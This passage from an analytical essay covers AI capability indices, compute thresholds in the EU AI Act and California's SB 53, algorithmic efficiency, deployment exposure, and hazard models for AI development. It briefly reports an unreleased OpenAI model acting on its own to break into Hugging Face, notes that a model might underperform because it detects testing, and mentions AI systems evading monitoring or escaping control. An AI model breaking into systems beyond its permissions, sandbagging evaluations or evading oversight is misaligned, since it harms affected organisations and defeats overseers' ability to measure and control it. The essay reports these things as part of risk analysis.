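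A computer program starts by giving every model the same capability and every benchmark the same difficulty, then adjusts these values until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible combinations. Where scores are missing, the program relies on overlaps between tests. If models A and B took one test, and B and C took another, it can compare A with C through B.

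The zero point and the size of a unit are arbitrary. Ho and colleagues put zero at the difficulty of the WinoGrande benchmark, which gives GPT-5 a capability of about 2.7. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) notes that Epoch AI later changed the units, and GPT-5's score became 150. Anthropic's version draws on about 300 models and hundreds of benchmarks, most of them private, so nobody can compare its scores directly with the public ones.

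Ho and colleagues accept that one number cannot fully describe a model's abilities. But models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others, so a single number is still informative. On benchmarks with more than 40 results, their method accounts for 81% of the variation in scores on average. It also predicts the length of tasks a model can complete better than most individual benchmarks do.

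### Order and distance

Lewis objects that the distances on these scales have no fixed meaning. A degree Celsius is the same amount of warming anywhere on a thermometer, but a point on a capability index has a constant size only because the index's designers assumed that every benchmark follows the same S-shaped curve. Other curves can fit the data just as well. The scale also depends on which benchmarks are available, and people design those to separate current models. If new benchmarks became better at detecting small differences, progress might look steady while it was slowing down.

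Measures can therefore give different rates of progress even when they rank models in much the same order. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) tested four measures for acceleration and found strong evidence of it in three.

The basic stock-threshold model withstands this objection better than one might expect, because it depends mainly on the order of capability levels. A planner who has safely reached some level can rule out every threshold below it, whatever numbers she gives to the levels. Changing the units doesn't change the stopping point either. If she halves the size of a unit, the gain and the hazard per unit both halve, so they still balance at the same level of capability. The same holds if she stretches some parts of the scale more than others, as long as she converts her beliefs about the threshold to the new scale.

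Distances on the capability scale matter when someone first forms beliefs about where the threshold lies. Suppose one person thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 on an index. A second person measures capability by the square of that index and thinks the threshold is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1 on the squared scale. At a level of 0.5 on the original index, the first person sees a 50% chance that the threshold lies at or below that point, and the second sees a 25% chance. Both assumptions sound neutral, but they lead the two people to stop at different levels of capability.

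Annual caps on increases in capability and safety buffers such as Anthropic's former sixfold margin have the same problem. Both require a given distance on the scale to mean about the same thing at every point.

### What one score hides

In a stock-threshold model, an AI system with a higher *Q* is always at least as close to the threshold. But a system can have a higher overall score and still be less dangerous in a particular field, so ranking systems correctly by overall score doesn't establish which is closer to the threshold in that field.

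Mythos Preview advanced unevenly. Anthropic restricted it largely because of its cyber skills. It was also more capable in biology than earlier models, but Anthropic judged that the overall risk from known biological and chemical weapons remained much the same. Its gains in AI research were above the earlier trend, but Anthropic concluded that they fell short of its threshold of two years of progress in one. Only one of 18 staff members surveyed thought the model could already replace an entry-level researcher or engineer. Anthropic acknowledges that other equally reasonable benchmarks could have made the overall jump look larger or smaller.

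An average score can hide the fact that a model has crossed a danger threshold. Suppose an index gives equal weight to cyber and biological ability, and the hidden threshold for a cyber catastrophe is a cyber score of 80. A model that scores 60 in both fields and a model that scores 90 in cyber and 30 in biology both have an overall score of 60, but only the second has passed the threshold.

Giving each danger its own scale may not fully solve the problem, because cyber ability alone has several parts. Safety frameworks already set separate thresholds for different dangers, and Epoch AI built an index from about fifteen cyber benchmarks. Epoch AI found that Mythos Preview was a clear advance in exploiting known flaws but could not say how much better it was at finding new ones. In May 2026, after 21 large organizations had gained access to the model, the number of serious flaws they recorded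 was 262% above its 2025 level. But Anthropic had also offered up to $100 million in credits for such work, so the organizations may have just searched harder. The model found one minor flaw in the heavily checked code of curl, a widely used data transfer tool.

Even if abilities are measured on separate scales, decisions about them are linked, because a single training run can raise them all at once. If the next model had a 10% chance of passing a cyber threshold and a 2% chance of passing a biological one, and the two were independent, the chance of passing neither would be about 88%. The developer would have to weigh the benefits of the whole model against both risks.

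Tests for specific dangers also cover only the dangers that somebody has thought to list. A general measure is most useful for the dangers that nobody has listed. If Pachocki is right that surprising abilities come mainly from better prediction, developers could treat a sharp fall in loss as a sign to look for new dangers, even before anyone knows which tests to run. Kaplan would supplement loss with an overall capability score for finished models, tests of whether a model can evade monitoring, and a measure of how much AI is speeding up AI research.

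## How better algorithms move a threshold set in computing power

A developer can calculate a model's capability score only after training it. Lawmakers want to decide earlier which models a law will cover, so in Europe and the United States they have used training compute, which a developer can work out before training begins.

### Where the legal lines stand

Developers commonly estimate training compute by multiplying the number of weights a model uses for each token by the number of tokens it will train on, then by six. A model that uses 500 billion weights for each token and trains on 20 trillion tokens would need about 6 × 10²⁵ operations (a 6 followed by 25 zeros).

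That model would fall between the two main legal thresholds. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses "systemic risk" if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. Developers of such models have had extra duties since August 2025, which the European Commission has been able to enforce since August 2026. California's SB 53 sets its threshold ten times higher, at 10²⁶. According to a California State Assembly analysis, developers above that threshold must publish a transparency report, and those with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also publish a safety framework.

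Two US federal rules also set a threshold at 10²⁶, but neither is in use. President Trump revoked the first, President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI, in January 2025. The second, the AI Diffusion Framework, was an export rule that placed requirements on models above that threshold, according to Kumar and Manning's *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* (2025). The Commerce Department announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. A bill that Anthropic drafted would set a federal threshold at 10²⁵, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), but Congress has not passed it.

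SB 53 shows why lawmakers like compute thresholds. The California Department of Technology must review the law's definitions every year, aiming for ones that are simple, that outsiders can verify, and that developers can apply before they start training. A compute threshold is simple and can be applied before training, which a capability test cannot.

Counting computing power in advance also lets a law impose duties during training. In August 2026, OpenAI asked California to extend SB 53 to models still in training or testing (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The break-in at Hugging Face had not triggered any of the state's disclosure rules.

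### Why the matching compute level falls

These lines work as danger thresholds only if a given amount of compute keeps producing about the same capability. Ho and colleagues use an equation that shows what happens when it does not:

*C = k × ln(T) + A*

Here *C* is a model's capability, *T* is its training compute, and *k* is how much capability rises as compute grows. *A* is the quality of the training methods, which rises as researchers find better ones.

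Suppose a model becomes dangerous at a fixed capability, *S*. Setting *C* equal to *S* and rearranging gives the compute needed to reach it:

*ln(T) = (S − A) / k*

As *A* rises, the compute requirement *T* falls, even though the danger is unchanged. If *A* rises by Δ*A* in a year, *T* is divided by exp(Δ*A*/*k*). Ho and colleagues estimate that *A* rises by 0.297 a year and that *k* is 0.168, so *T* falls each year to about a sixth of its previous value.

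At that rate, a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today will take 10²⁵ in about 15 months. A developer can therefore cross the hidden threshold without increasing its compute. If it limits itself to 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations, a quarter of today's requirement, it will be able to reach the dangerous capability in about nine months.

Better algorithms undermine the basic model's rule that a level is safe once someone has reached it without a catastrophe. Suppose a developer safely trained a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations a year ago. With today's methods, 10²⁵ operations would produce the same capability. The earlier success doesn't show that a new model trained with 6 × 10²⁵ operations would be safe, because it would be more capable than anything the developer has tried.

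A planner could keep the threshold fixed by measuring the stock in effective compute, as Anthropic did for its testing timetable. But the stock would then rise whenever methods improved, even if she never approved a larger training run, so she would lose direct control of it.

### How fast it falls

Better algorithms are reducing the computing power needed to train AI models, but the rate is less certain. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020) found that the computing power needed for high-interest tasks was falling faster than predicted by Moore's law, the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put the gain in training efficiency at threefold a year, or about 27-fold by the end of 2026. At sixfold a year, the gain over three years would be 216-fold.

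Ho and colleagues' own estimate is six, with a range of 1 to 50. Their central estimate is nine for the models with the best methods at each date, rather than the most capable models. The table applies these rates to a capability that needs 10²⁶ operations today.

| Yearly gain | Basis | Time until 10²⁵ is enough | Needed after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1× | Ho and colleagues, low end | Never | 10²⁶ |
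| 3× | *International AI Safety Report* | 25 months | 1.1 × 10²⁵ |
| 6× | Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 15 months | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 9× | Ho and colleagues, best methods | 13 months | 1.2 × 10²⁴ |
| 50× | Ho and colleagues, high end | 7 months | 4 × 10²² |

The range is wide mainly because *k* is hard to estimate. Ho and colleagues estimated it from three families of Llama models, with only four models in each. If compute raises capability less than they think, better algorithms must account for more of the progress. The Llama 2 family implies a fourfold yearly gain, and the Llama 3.1 family implies a twentyfold one.

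Their equation also assumes that methods improve equally for small and large models, which they did not have enough data to test. It describes general capability, so the compute needed for a specific danger, such as designing a pathogen, could fall at a different rate.

Better algorithms seem to account for a large part of recent progress. Ho and colleagues estimate that capability would rise by about 0.3 units a year if compute were held constant, compared with an overall rise of 0.55 for the most capable models. The forum essay *My picture of the present in AI* attributes a larger share to algorithms, perhaps 60% or 80%.

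The rate of efficiency gains may also be rising. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reports that an independent monitoring group found Anthropic was developing its systems about twice as quickly as a year earlier. Development speed is a broader measure than training efficiency, but if efficiency gains also came twice as fast, the fall from 10²⁶ to 10²⁵ would take under eight months.

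### Leading models below the line

In his December 2026 article on pacing, Kaplan disclosed that most Claude models released that year, including some that set new records, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that he credited rapid algorithmic progress. The figure includes reinforcement learning, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a forum thread about the disclosure.

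SB 53 also counts reinforcement learning, so those models are not "frontier models" under California law. Anthropic is still covered if it has started to train even one model above the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, replying in the thread, guesses that the largest Claude models used more than 10²⁶ operations.

The disclosure shows that a threshold meant to identify the most advanced models now misses some of them, though it doesn't show where any danger begins.

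It also complicates an objection to lower thresholds. On November 30, the former White House AI adviser David Sacks argued that leading models used about 100 times as much compute as a 10²⁵ threshold, and that a law using that threshold would burden smaller developers. EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026) gives his figure for those models as roughly 10²⁷. That may be right for the largest models, but Kaplan's statement four days later means that most of the year's Claude models exceeded 10²⁵ by less than a factor of ten.

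Better algorithms could increase the amount of hardware that inspectors have to watch under an international agreement. Under a proposal called Plan A, developers would publish their algorithmic advances because inspectors would be monitoring every computing cluster large enough to exploit them. backslashN worries that if leading models need less compute than the plan's designers assumed, smaller, unmonitored clusters could become dangerous sooner.

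Nesov thinks the effect of better algorithms on a compute threshold depends on how much compute the more dangerous abilities require. He supposes that Claude Fable 5.0 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations and that newer methods are three times as efficient. Matching it would then still take 10²⁶ operations. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) concludes that monitoring must either be wide from the start or expand over time.

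Cheaper hardware adds to the difficulty. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* estimates that a dollar buys about 1.3 times as many operations each year. Combined with a threefold annual gain from better algorithms, that makes a given capability about 900 times cheaper to train after five years. The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, projected a similar drop of about 1,000-fold. Cheaper chips let more developers afford the operations a model needs, though they don't reduce the number of operations.

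Developers of open-weight models, which anyone can download, are already close behind the leaders. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026), Raschka calculated that the best open-weight model trailed the best closed models by about three months in December 2026. In October 2026, Epoch AI put the gap in cyber ability at six to seven months. Epoch AI had earlier found that open models small enough to run on a consumer graphics card were a year or less behind.

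These lags reflect more than algorithmic efficiency, because a follower can also add compute or learn from a leader's outputs. At a sixfold yearly gain in efficiency, three months of progress would reduce the compute requirement by only about a third. But the lags limit how long a rule that covers only the leaders can keep others from gaining a capability.

### What the count leaves out

SB 53 counts the compute used for the original training run and for any later training or other material changes the developer makes to the model. Its definition does not mention the compute used to train a different model whose answers the developer used as training data. Training on another model's answers, called *distillation*, can give a small model some of a large one's ability. Ho and colleagues excluded distilled models from their efficiency estimates because such models benefit from the compute used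 to train other models.

Even a computing total that includes reinforcement learning may not reflect what that training achieves. Two developers could use the same number of operations on practice tasks and get very different results because one designed better tasks.

The count also leaves out the compute used when people run the model. Many recent models can use it to work on a problem for longer, try several approaches and check their answers. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) found in March 2026 that modest limits on this compute led testers to underestimate ability on cyber tasks. AISI's *More compute, more capability* shows that raising the limits changes both the measured capability and the difficulty of the tasks that AI systems can solve. Two people can therefore get quite different capabilities from the same model, though its legal compute count is the same.

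Using AI is also getting cheaper. Epoch AI estimated in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (2026) that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score has been falling about 13-fold a year. The cost of scoring 75% on a PhD-level science test fell from about 30 cents a question in January 2025 to 0.04 cents in under 18 months.

The cost in that example fell far faster than the average, and other estimates vary too. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites yearly declines of about 3-fold on one mathematics test and 24-fold on another. These figures measure the cost of running models, not how fast training requirements are falling. But they do mean a user with a fixed budget can afford many more attempts at a difficult task each year.

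### Compute as a first filter

*Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) makes a more modest case for compute thresholds. It argues that regulators should use them to identify models that might be risky, then require notification, capability evaluations and risk assessments. The results can inform the choice of safeguards. It also recommends that regulators update the thresholds and combine them with other measures.

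This answers much of the criticism, since a first filter does not have to locate the hidden threshold. If it flags a harmless model, the developer loses some time on tests. Missing a dangerous model is the serious error, and a fixed compute threshold makes it more likely as algorithms improve.

To keep covering a dangerous capability as algorithms improve, regulators would have to set the line low enough to last until the next revision takes effect. If algorithms become six times more efficient each year, a line that must last one year should be no higher than a sixth of the compute the capability needs today, and a line that must last two years should be no higher than one thirty-sixth. If the capability now takes 10²⁶ operations, the two-year line would have to be about 2.8 × 10²⁴, well below even the EU's line.

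Two years is a realistic interval between changes to California's threshold. The state's Department of Technology must make its first recommendations by January 1, 2027, but the Legislature then has to change the law. The EU AI Act is more flexible because it allows the European Commission to adjust the threshold as algorithms improve and to designate individual models below it as subject to the same rules.

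Regulators also face pressure to raise the threshold. The law firm Orrick's *California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act* (2025) warns that a fixed threshold may cover more developers over time as computing technology advances and investment continues. Kumar and Manning forecast that between 103 and 306 models will exceed 10²⁵ operations by the end of 2028. Epoch AI concludes that regulators will have to cope with large numbers of models or raise their thresholds. Raising them would keep the workload manageable, but it would move them away from the level of computing power at which models become dangerous, which is falling.

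A revision would also require information that the filter does not produce. To decide how low to set the threshold, regulators need to know the smallest amount of compute that can produce a dangerous capability. They would have to test some models below the current threshold, whose developers may have no duty to cooperate, and get accurate compute figures. Nesov had guessed that the Claude Opus 4 models took about 3 × 10²⁶ operations to pretrain, but he lowered his estimate after Kaplan's disclosure.

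A low threshold is easier to justify if crossing it triggers only a brief notification and a basic test, with heavier duties depending on the results. SB 53's revenue test also exempts small companies from the heavier duties, but regardless of how dangerous their models are. California may soon rely less on the threshold. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes a report that recommends baseline standards for all AI companies and independent testing throughout training, development and deployment.

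## How deployment and defences change what capability level is dangerous

Even if we could measure every model's capability correctly on a single scale, the dangerous level would still depend on who can use the model and what defences are in place. A model that is good at finding software flaws does little harm if only a few vetted defenders can use it, but it could be disastrous if anyone can download it before software companies have repaired those flaws.

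In *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework*, Tse, Galeev and colleagues (2026) judge danger by what the model can do, who might misuse it, how people deploy it, and how resilient society is. In stock-threshold terms, a change in any of the last three factors can move the hidden threshold *S* without changing the stock *Q*.

### Calculating the harm a model adds

Anterola and colleagues turn this idea into a calculation. For each kind of attack, they estimate

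*expected harm = N × P × h*

where *N* is the number of attempts a year, *P* is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and *h* is the harm from each success. The harm that AI adds is the expected harm with AI minus the expected harm without it. They add this up over all kinds of attack, then multiply by an *exposure factor* for the release condition. The factor is 1 for a public online service, more for downloadable weights and less for restricted access.

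For example, they assume that criminals make 50,000 ransomware attacks a year on large companies, that half succeed, and that each success costs $4 million. That comes to $100 billion a year without AI. They then suppose that a model as capable as Mythos Preview leads to 5,000 more attempts, of which 60% succeed, which adds $12 billion. This counts only the new attempts. If the model also raised the success rate of the original 50,000 from 50% to 60%, it would add another $20 billion.

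Across ten kinds of cyberattack, the added harm for a public service totals about $68 billion a year, but this figure varies greatly with the release condition.

| Release condition | Exposure factor | Added harm per year |
|---|---|---|
| Downloadable weights | 2 | $136 billion |
| Public service | 1 | $68 billion |
| Public service with safety filters | 0.45 to 0.60 | $39 billion |
| Vetted users only | 0.001 to 0.09 | $0.3 billion |
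| Developer's staff only | About 0 | Under $0.01 billion |

Anterola and colleagues compare these totals with the $1 billion in property damage from a single incident that California's SB 53 treats as catastrophic. The comparison is loose because their totals combine a year of mostly small crimes. By their figures, the total is far above $1 billion when the model is a public service and below it when only vetted users have access. Safeguards would have to cut exposure to about 1.5% of its normal level to bring the total for a public service below $1 billion.

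Suppose, for illustration, that each extra point on a capability index raises the added harm by 10%. Publishing a model's weights doubles the harm compared with offering the model through a public service, so the model would reach any given level of harm at a score about seven points lower. The safety filters in the table would add about six points to the score at which a model reaches that harm.

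The dollar figures illustrate a method, and Anterola and colleagues warn against using them for release decisions. They chose most of the inputs, including every exposure factor. Their starting estimate of global cybercrime, $500 billion a year, has a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. The 60% success rate comes from tests on a practice network. Multiplying estimates for each stage of such an attack instead gives 8.4%, which would reduce the $12 billion in the example to under $2 billion. They make a strong claim only for public access, where their estimate exceeds $1 billion across the whole range of cybercrime estimates.

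Even that result doesn't identify a capability threshold. In the same calculation, a model that never completed the practice attack would still add $49.9 billion a year, because most of the total comes from common crimes such as phishing. So a much less capable public model would already have added far more than $1 billion.

Some of the exposure factors are also questionable. Downloadable weights get a factor of 2 for every type of attacker, but Tse and colleagues point out that running and retraining the largest open models takes substantial computing power and expertise. They think the danger from those models comes mainly from well-resourced attackers. Z.AI, one of the organizations behind their framework, has an interest in the question because it develops AI models, but the technical point is reasonable.

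The near-zero factor for internal use accounts for misuse by staff and theft of the weights, but not for a model that acts on its own, as OpenAI's unreleased model did when it broke into Hugging Face. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) argues that a model able to help design dangerous pathogens is concerning as soon as it exists, whether or not anyone can buy access. That is a good reason to start security work early, even if release increases the danger further.

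### Why biology gets no number

Anterola and colleagues apply the same formula to biological weapons, measuring harm in casualties, but decline to put numbers in it. Cyber analysts can check their estimates against crime surveys, breach reports and practice networks. There have been almost no modern attempts at sophisticated biological attacks. Nobody has observed a success rate for the whole process, and the casualties are hypothetical. Experts can still estimate each stage, but they have no record of attacks to test those estimates against.

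The available experiments cover only parts of the problem. In a 2024 exercise by RAND, a US research organization, attack plans from teams with access to AI models were not significantly more viable than plans from teams with only the internet. Anthropic later ran trials in which people wrote laboratory protocols with and without a model's help. Claude Opus 4 raised their scores 1.82-fold and Opus 4.5 1.97-fold, but Anthropic judged the next model, Opus 4.6, slightly less helpful. The trials were small, so these differences may be noise. A model might also perform worse because it detects that it is being tested.

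### When a gradual change looks like a threshold

An attack usually takes several steps, and all of them have to work. The chance that the attack succeeds is the product of each step's chance of success, given that the earlier steps succeeded. With ten steps and a 70% chance at each, the attack succeeds 2.8% of the time. If the chance at each step rises to 90%, it succeeds 35% of the time.

| Chance of success at each of ten steps | One attempt succeeds | At least one of 20 independent attempts succeeds |
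|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% | 2% |
| 70% | 2.8% | 44% |
| 80% | 11% | 90% |
| 90% | 35% | Over 99.9% |
| 95% | 60% | Over 99.9% |

Someone who counted only completed attacks would see almost none for a long time and then a great many, even though the attackers' skill had improved smoothly. The apparent threshold also depends on how many times attackers can try. A single attempt becomes more likely than not to succeed when the chance of success at each step reaches about 93%. With 20 attempts, at least one success becomes more likely than not when that chance reaches about 71%.

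Results on the 32-step practice attack follow a similar pattern. Anterola and colleagues report that Claude Opus 4.5 completed 11 steps on average and Opus 4.6 completed 16, but neither finished the attack in a combined 25 runs. GPT-5.5 and Mythos Preview both averaged 22 steps, but GPT-5.5 finished in two of ten runs and Mythos Preview in six. Chance may explain much of that difference, since Mythos Preview finished only three times in an earlier test.

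Anterola and colleagues propose a declared threshold at the point where a model's rate of finishing the attack is clearly above zero. They would fix the computing budget for the test at 100 million tokens, since the result depends on it. Even this simple threshold therefore depends partly on a choice about resources.

How sharp the rise looks also depends on the scale. On the S-shaped curve that Ho and colleagues use for benchmark scores, with its steepness set to 1, success on a single task rises from 10% to 90% over 4.4 units of capability. If each of ten steps follows that curve, success on the whole chain rises from 10% to 90% over 3.2 units, starting from a higher capability level. Chaining the steps mostly delays the rise and narrows it by only about a quarter.

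Real attacks are less regular than the example. Attackers may have several ways to complete a step. If each of three routes has an independent 30% chance of working and they can try them all, the chance that at least one works is 66%. But a single bottleneck limits the chance that the whole attack succeeds. If one step in making a biological weapon has only a 1% chance of success because it takes hands-on skill, perfect advice on every other step cannot raise the overall chance above 1%.

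Danger could then rise sharply when AI removed the bottleneck, even if general capability had hardly changed. Anterola and colleagues see signs that such barriers are weakening, citing AI systems that plan gene-editing experiments and assist people in the laboratory. None of the work they cite demonstrates a complete weapon.

Attackers also differ in what they lack. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes the path to harm as a ladder on which every attacker already has some rungs. AI adds more, and the danger depends on which are still missing. Models could therefore become dangerous in the hands of an expert team well before they become dangerous in the hands of a novice.

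Whether a threshold model fits therefore depends on the catastrophe. Cybercrime losses come from many attackers who become more effective at different levels of capability, so the total is likely to rise gradually. A planner could treat those losses as an ordinary cost that grows with the stock. A single engineered pandemic could be catastrophic, so a steep rise in one group's chance of success would be closer to a threshold. But if each attempt has a 2.8% chance of succeeding, one failed attempt doesn't prove that the capability level is safe, because somebody may try again.

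### State hazard and step hazard

In his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom distinguished two kinds of danger. *State hazard*, the kind in hazard-rate models, builds up with time spent in a given condition, such as operating AI at a certain level of capability. *Step hazard* comes from advancing to a new level, however long the advance takes.

The basic stock-threshold model includes only step hazard. If operating AI at some level also carries a lasting state hazard, staying at that level is unsafe, even for a planner who reached it without a catastrophe.

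Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, combines step and state hazards by adding them. A total hazard of *H* gives a probability of catastrophe of 1 − e^(−*H*). For example, if an advance carries a step hazard of 0.2 and operating AI carries a state hazard of 0.01 a month, an advance that takes one year has a total hazard of 0.32, or a 27% chance of catastrophe. If the same advance takes two years, the total is 0.44, or a 36% chance. A one-year pause avoids the step hazard but still carries an 11% chance of catastrophe, and a ten-year pause carries a 70% chance. With no state hazard, the advance would carry an 18% chance at either speed, and the pause would be safe.

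In *Existential Risk and Growth*, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2024) use this point to argue for faster progress. They calculate total risk by multiplying the yearly hazard at each level of technology by the years spent there, then adding the results. If the yearly hazard depends only on the level, moving faster through dangerous levels reduces the total. Stopping forever at a level with a constant positive hazard makes a catastrophe inevitable, as in the hazard-rate models. In a newer version of the paper, Trammell and Aschenbrenner (2025) criticize earlier work for assuming that stagnation is perfectly safe, and find that risk is typically lowest at a growth rate above zero.

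The result changes if progress itself creates the danger. In their 2024 version, Trammell and Aschenbrenner let the yearly hazard depend on the speed of progress. If doubling the speed doubles the hazard, the total risk incurred in reaching a given level is the same at any speed. If doubling the speed more than doubles the hazard, faster progress raises the total risk. When all the danger comes from progress, stopping is safest.

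The business newsletter 2PM's *Strategy* (2026) goes too far in concluding from the newer version that pausing does not reduce danger once some danger exists. The argument against stopping concerns a permanent halt, and a temporary pause could still reduce the total risk if people used it to lower the hazards ahead. If a second year of preparation halved both hazards throughout the advance in the example above, the two-year advance would have a 20% chance of catastrophe, compared with 27% for the one-year advance.

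Trammell and Aschenbrenner acknowledge that their case for speed assumes that all technologies accelerate together, including protective ones. In one of their examples, protection improves over time at a rate that doesn't depend on the pace of technology, and accelerating technology lowers the chance of long-run survival from above zero to zero. They also say that their results are not an argument against regulating dangerous technologies. Even where speed helps, the benefit can be modest. In one of their simulations, jumping ten years ahead raises the chance of long-run survival, initially about 65%, by only 0.7 percentage points.

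The size of the state hazard matters more than whether it is exactly zero. According to *Superintelligence 27*, a discussion of Bostrom's book, he judged the dangers of waiting without advanced AI to be low compared with the step hazard of creating it. *How Do AI Timelines Affect Existential Risk?* (2022) also treats superhuman AI as a step risk, but notes that delay exposes people to other dangers for longer. Bostrom was writing before the public had capable AI systems, which add a state hazard of their own.

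A developer that keeps control of a model's weights can reduce some of the hazard by restricting who uses the model. Tse and colleagues conclude that developers who plan to publish weights should set lower warning levels, because they give up that control at release.

### How defenses move the threshold

Society can also reduce the harm from a model that is already in wide use. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) describes three kinds of measures, which roughly match the three terms of the expected-harm formula. Measures that discourage or prevent dangerous use reduce the number of attempts. Defences such as software patches lower the chance that an attempt succeeds, and remedies such as vaccines and emergency plans limit the harm from a success. Halving all three terms would cut the expected harm to an eighth. If each point of capability still added 10% to the harm, the danger level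 would rise by about 22 points.

Some of these measures have little to do with AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) gives the example of screening orders for synthetic DNA, so that companies can catch dangerous sequences before making them. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, Toner suggests training the operators of critical infrastructure, stockpiling protective equipment and improving disease monitoring.

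AI can strengthen defenses too. Anterola and colleagues mention TitanCA, a system of AI agents that found 203 previously unknown flaws in open-source software, which defenders can repair if they find them before attackers do. The paper's harm estimate leaves out defensive uses of AI. When the researchers assume that defenders prevent 75% of the added harm from phishing and other common crimes, the total for a public service falls from $68 billion to $31 billion. If defenders prevented all of it, about $18 billion would remain, mostly from more skilled attacks on large companies.

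Defences take time to build, though, and dangerous abilities spread. Toner calls the period between the first model with an ability and its wide availability an "adaptation buffer". During that time, people know what attackers will soon be able to do and can prepare for it. Toner prefers using the buffer to prepare over trying to permanently stop an ability from spreading. As the ability became cheaper to reproduce, a ban would have to cover more people and become more intrusive each year.

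The buffer may be short. Toner expected openly available models to catch up with the leading ones in months or years, and Epoch AI's estimate of six to seven months for cyber ability is near the short end. A software company can repair a flaw in that time, but replacing old equipment across a power grid takes much longer. Toner doubts that adaptation would be enough if rapid AI progress brought several new threats within a few years, and is less confident that it would work against AI systems that escape human control.

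*Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) raises a similar worry about AI that speeds up its own development. It argues that society's defenses depend on how much time governments have after learning of a dangerous ability before it spreads to malicious users. It also accepts that wider access can strengthen defenses. Tse and colleagues make the same case for open models, which defenders can adapt and run on their own equipment without depending on a few companies.

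Rapid progress does not prove that defenses are falling behind. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that existing restrictions may already cover a new ability, or a developer may delay its release until better controls are ready. Safety depends on the size of each change and the remaining margin. Suppose the danger level is 12 points above today's capability. If capability rises by 10 points a year and better defenses raise the danger level by 6, the margin lasts three years. If capability rises by only 5 points a year, the margin grows. A slower pace can therefore make an advance safer, which is impossible in the basic model because its threshold is fixed.

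The margin can also disappear without any change in capability. Weights might leak, a government might stop screening DNA orders, or hospitals might let their emergency supplies run down. Any of these could lower the danger level, and a 12-point fall would bring it down to the current stock. Detecting this requires measuring society as well as AI. *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes indicators of how vulnerable a society is, how well it can respond to a shock and how well it can make lasting changes. These differ between countries, so the same model could be past the danger level in one country but not in another.

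## What changes when several developers share one threshold

The basic model has a single planner, but several companies are advancing AI capabilities. Each keeps most of the profit from its own progress, while a catastrophe would harm all of them and everyone else.

In the earlier worked example, where each unit of stock brings a gain of 2 and a catastrophe does damage of 1, a single planner stops at a stock of 0.5. If four developers instead share the damage equally, and whichever one advances keeps the gain, each compares a gain of 2 with a quarter of the expected damage and does not stop until the stock reaches 0.875. Starting from 0.2, the chance of a catastrophe before stopping rises from 37.5% to 84%.

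The losses from some catastrophes can't be divided like this. If everyone dies, each developer loses everything, no matter how many others do too. Whether developers still go too far depends on how their actions combine and what they gain by being ahead.

### When everyone's use adds up

In Diekert's model, a single planner takes one step or none, but he designed the model mainly to study groups. In one of his examples, whale-watching operators know that the whales tolerate the current number of tours. An operator who adds a tour keeps the income from it, but if there are too many tours, the whales leave and every operator loses.

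If the operators know the limit and are patient enough, they can all keep to it without a binding agreement, because anyone who exceeds it destroys the business. Suppose the limit is half of the available resource and the benefit grows with the square root of use. By Diekert's formula, two operators will keep to the limit if they value a benefit next period at 42% or more of the same benefit now. For ten operators the figure rises to 70%, because each has a smaller share to protect and more to gain by exceeding the limit.

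There is also a second equilibrium, a situation in which no user gains by changing course alone. If each user expects the others to take everything at once, holding back saves nothing, so they all take as much as they can immediately.

Both outcomes remain possible when nobody knows the threshold, unless the safe level of use is too low to sustain caution. In the cautious equilibrium, the users increase their total use once, usually by more than a planner would choose, and stay at the new level if the resource survives. The table applies Diekert's formula to the earlier case, in which the threshold is equally likely to be anywhere up to 1 and a benefit next period is worth 80% of the same benefit now.

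| Number of users | Chance of collapse, starting from a safe level of 0.2 | Chance of collapse, starting from 0.5 | Safe level at which everyone stays put |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25% | 0% | 0.38 |
| 2 | 33% | 0% | 0.43 |
| 5 | 58% | 8% | 0.53 |
| 10 | 100% | 50% | 0.64 |

More users mean more risk, but a valuable status quo can cancel this effect. At a safe level of 0.65, even ten users can stay put, as a single planner would. This cautious outcome is fairly robust, because in Diekert's ten-user example restraint is the better choice over a wide range of starting levels, even for a user who thinks it more likely than not that none of the others will hold back.

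Like whale-watching operators, AI companies that earn a great deal from their present systems have a lot to lose. But one operator's extra tour doesn't make another's tours less valuable unless the whales leave, whereas an AI company that stops improving its systems may lose customers to a rival that continues.

### When only the highest level counts

*Competitive development of dangerous technologies* (Polborn, 2025) models this rivalry and applies the model to AI. Each of *N* players chooses how far to loosen the restrictions on a technology. Looser restrictions make the technology stronger, so each player's chosen level can represent the stock, *Q*. If any player reaches the hidden threshold, all suffer the catastrophe, so the risk depends only on the highest level anyone chooses.

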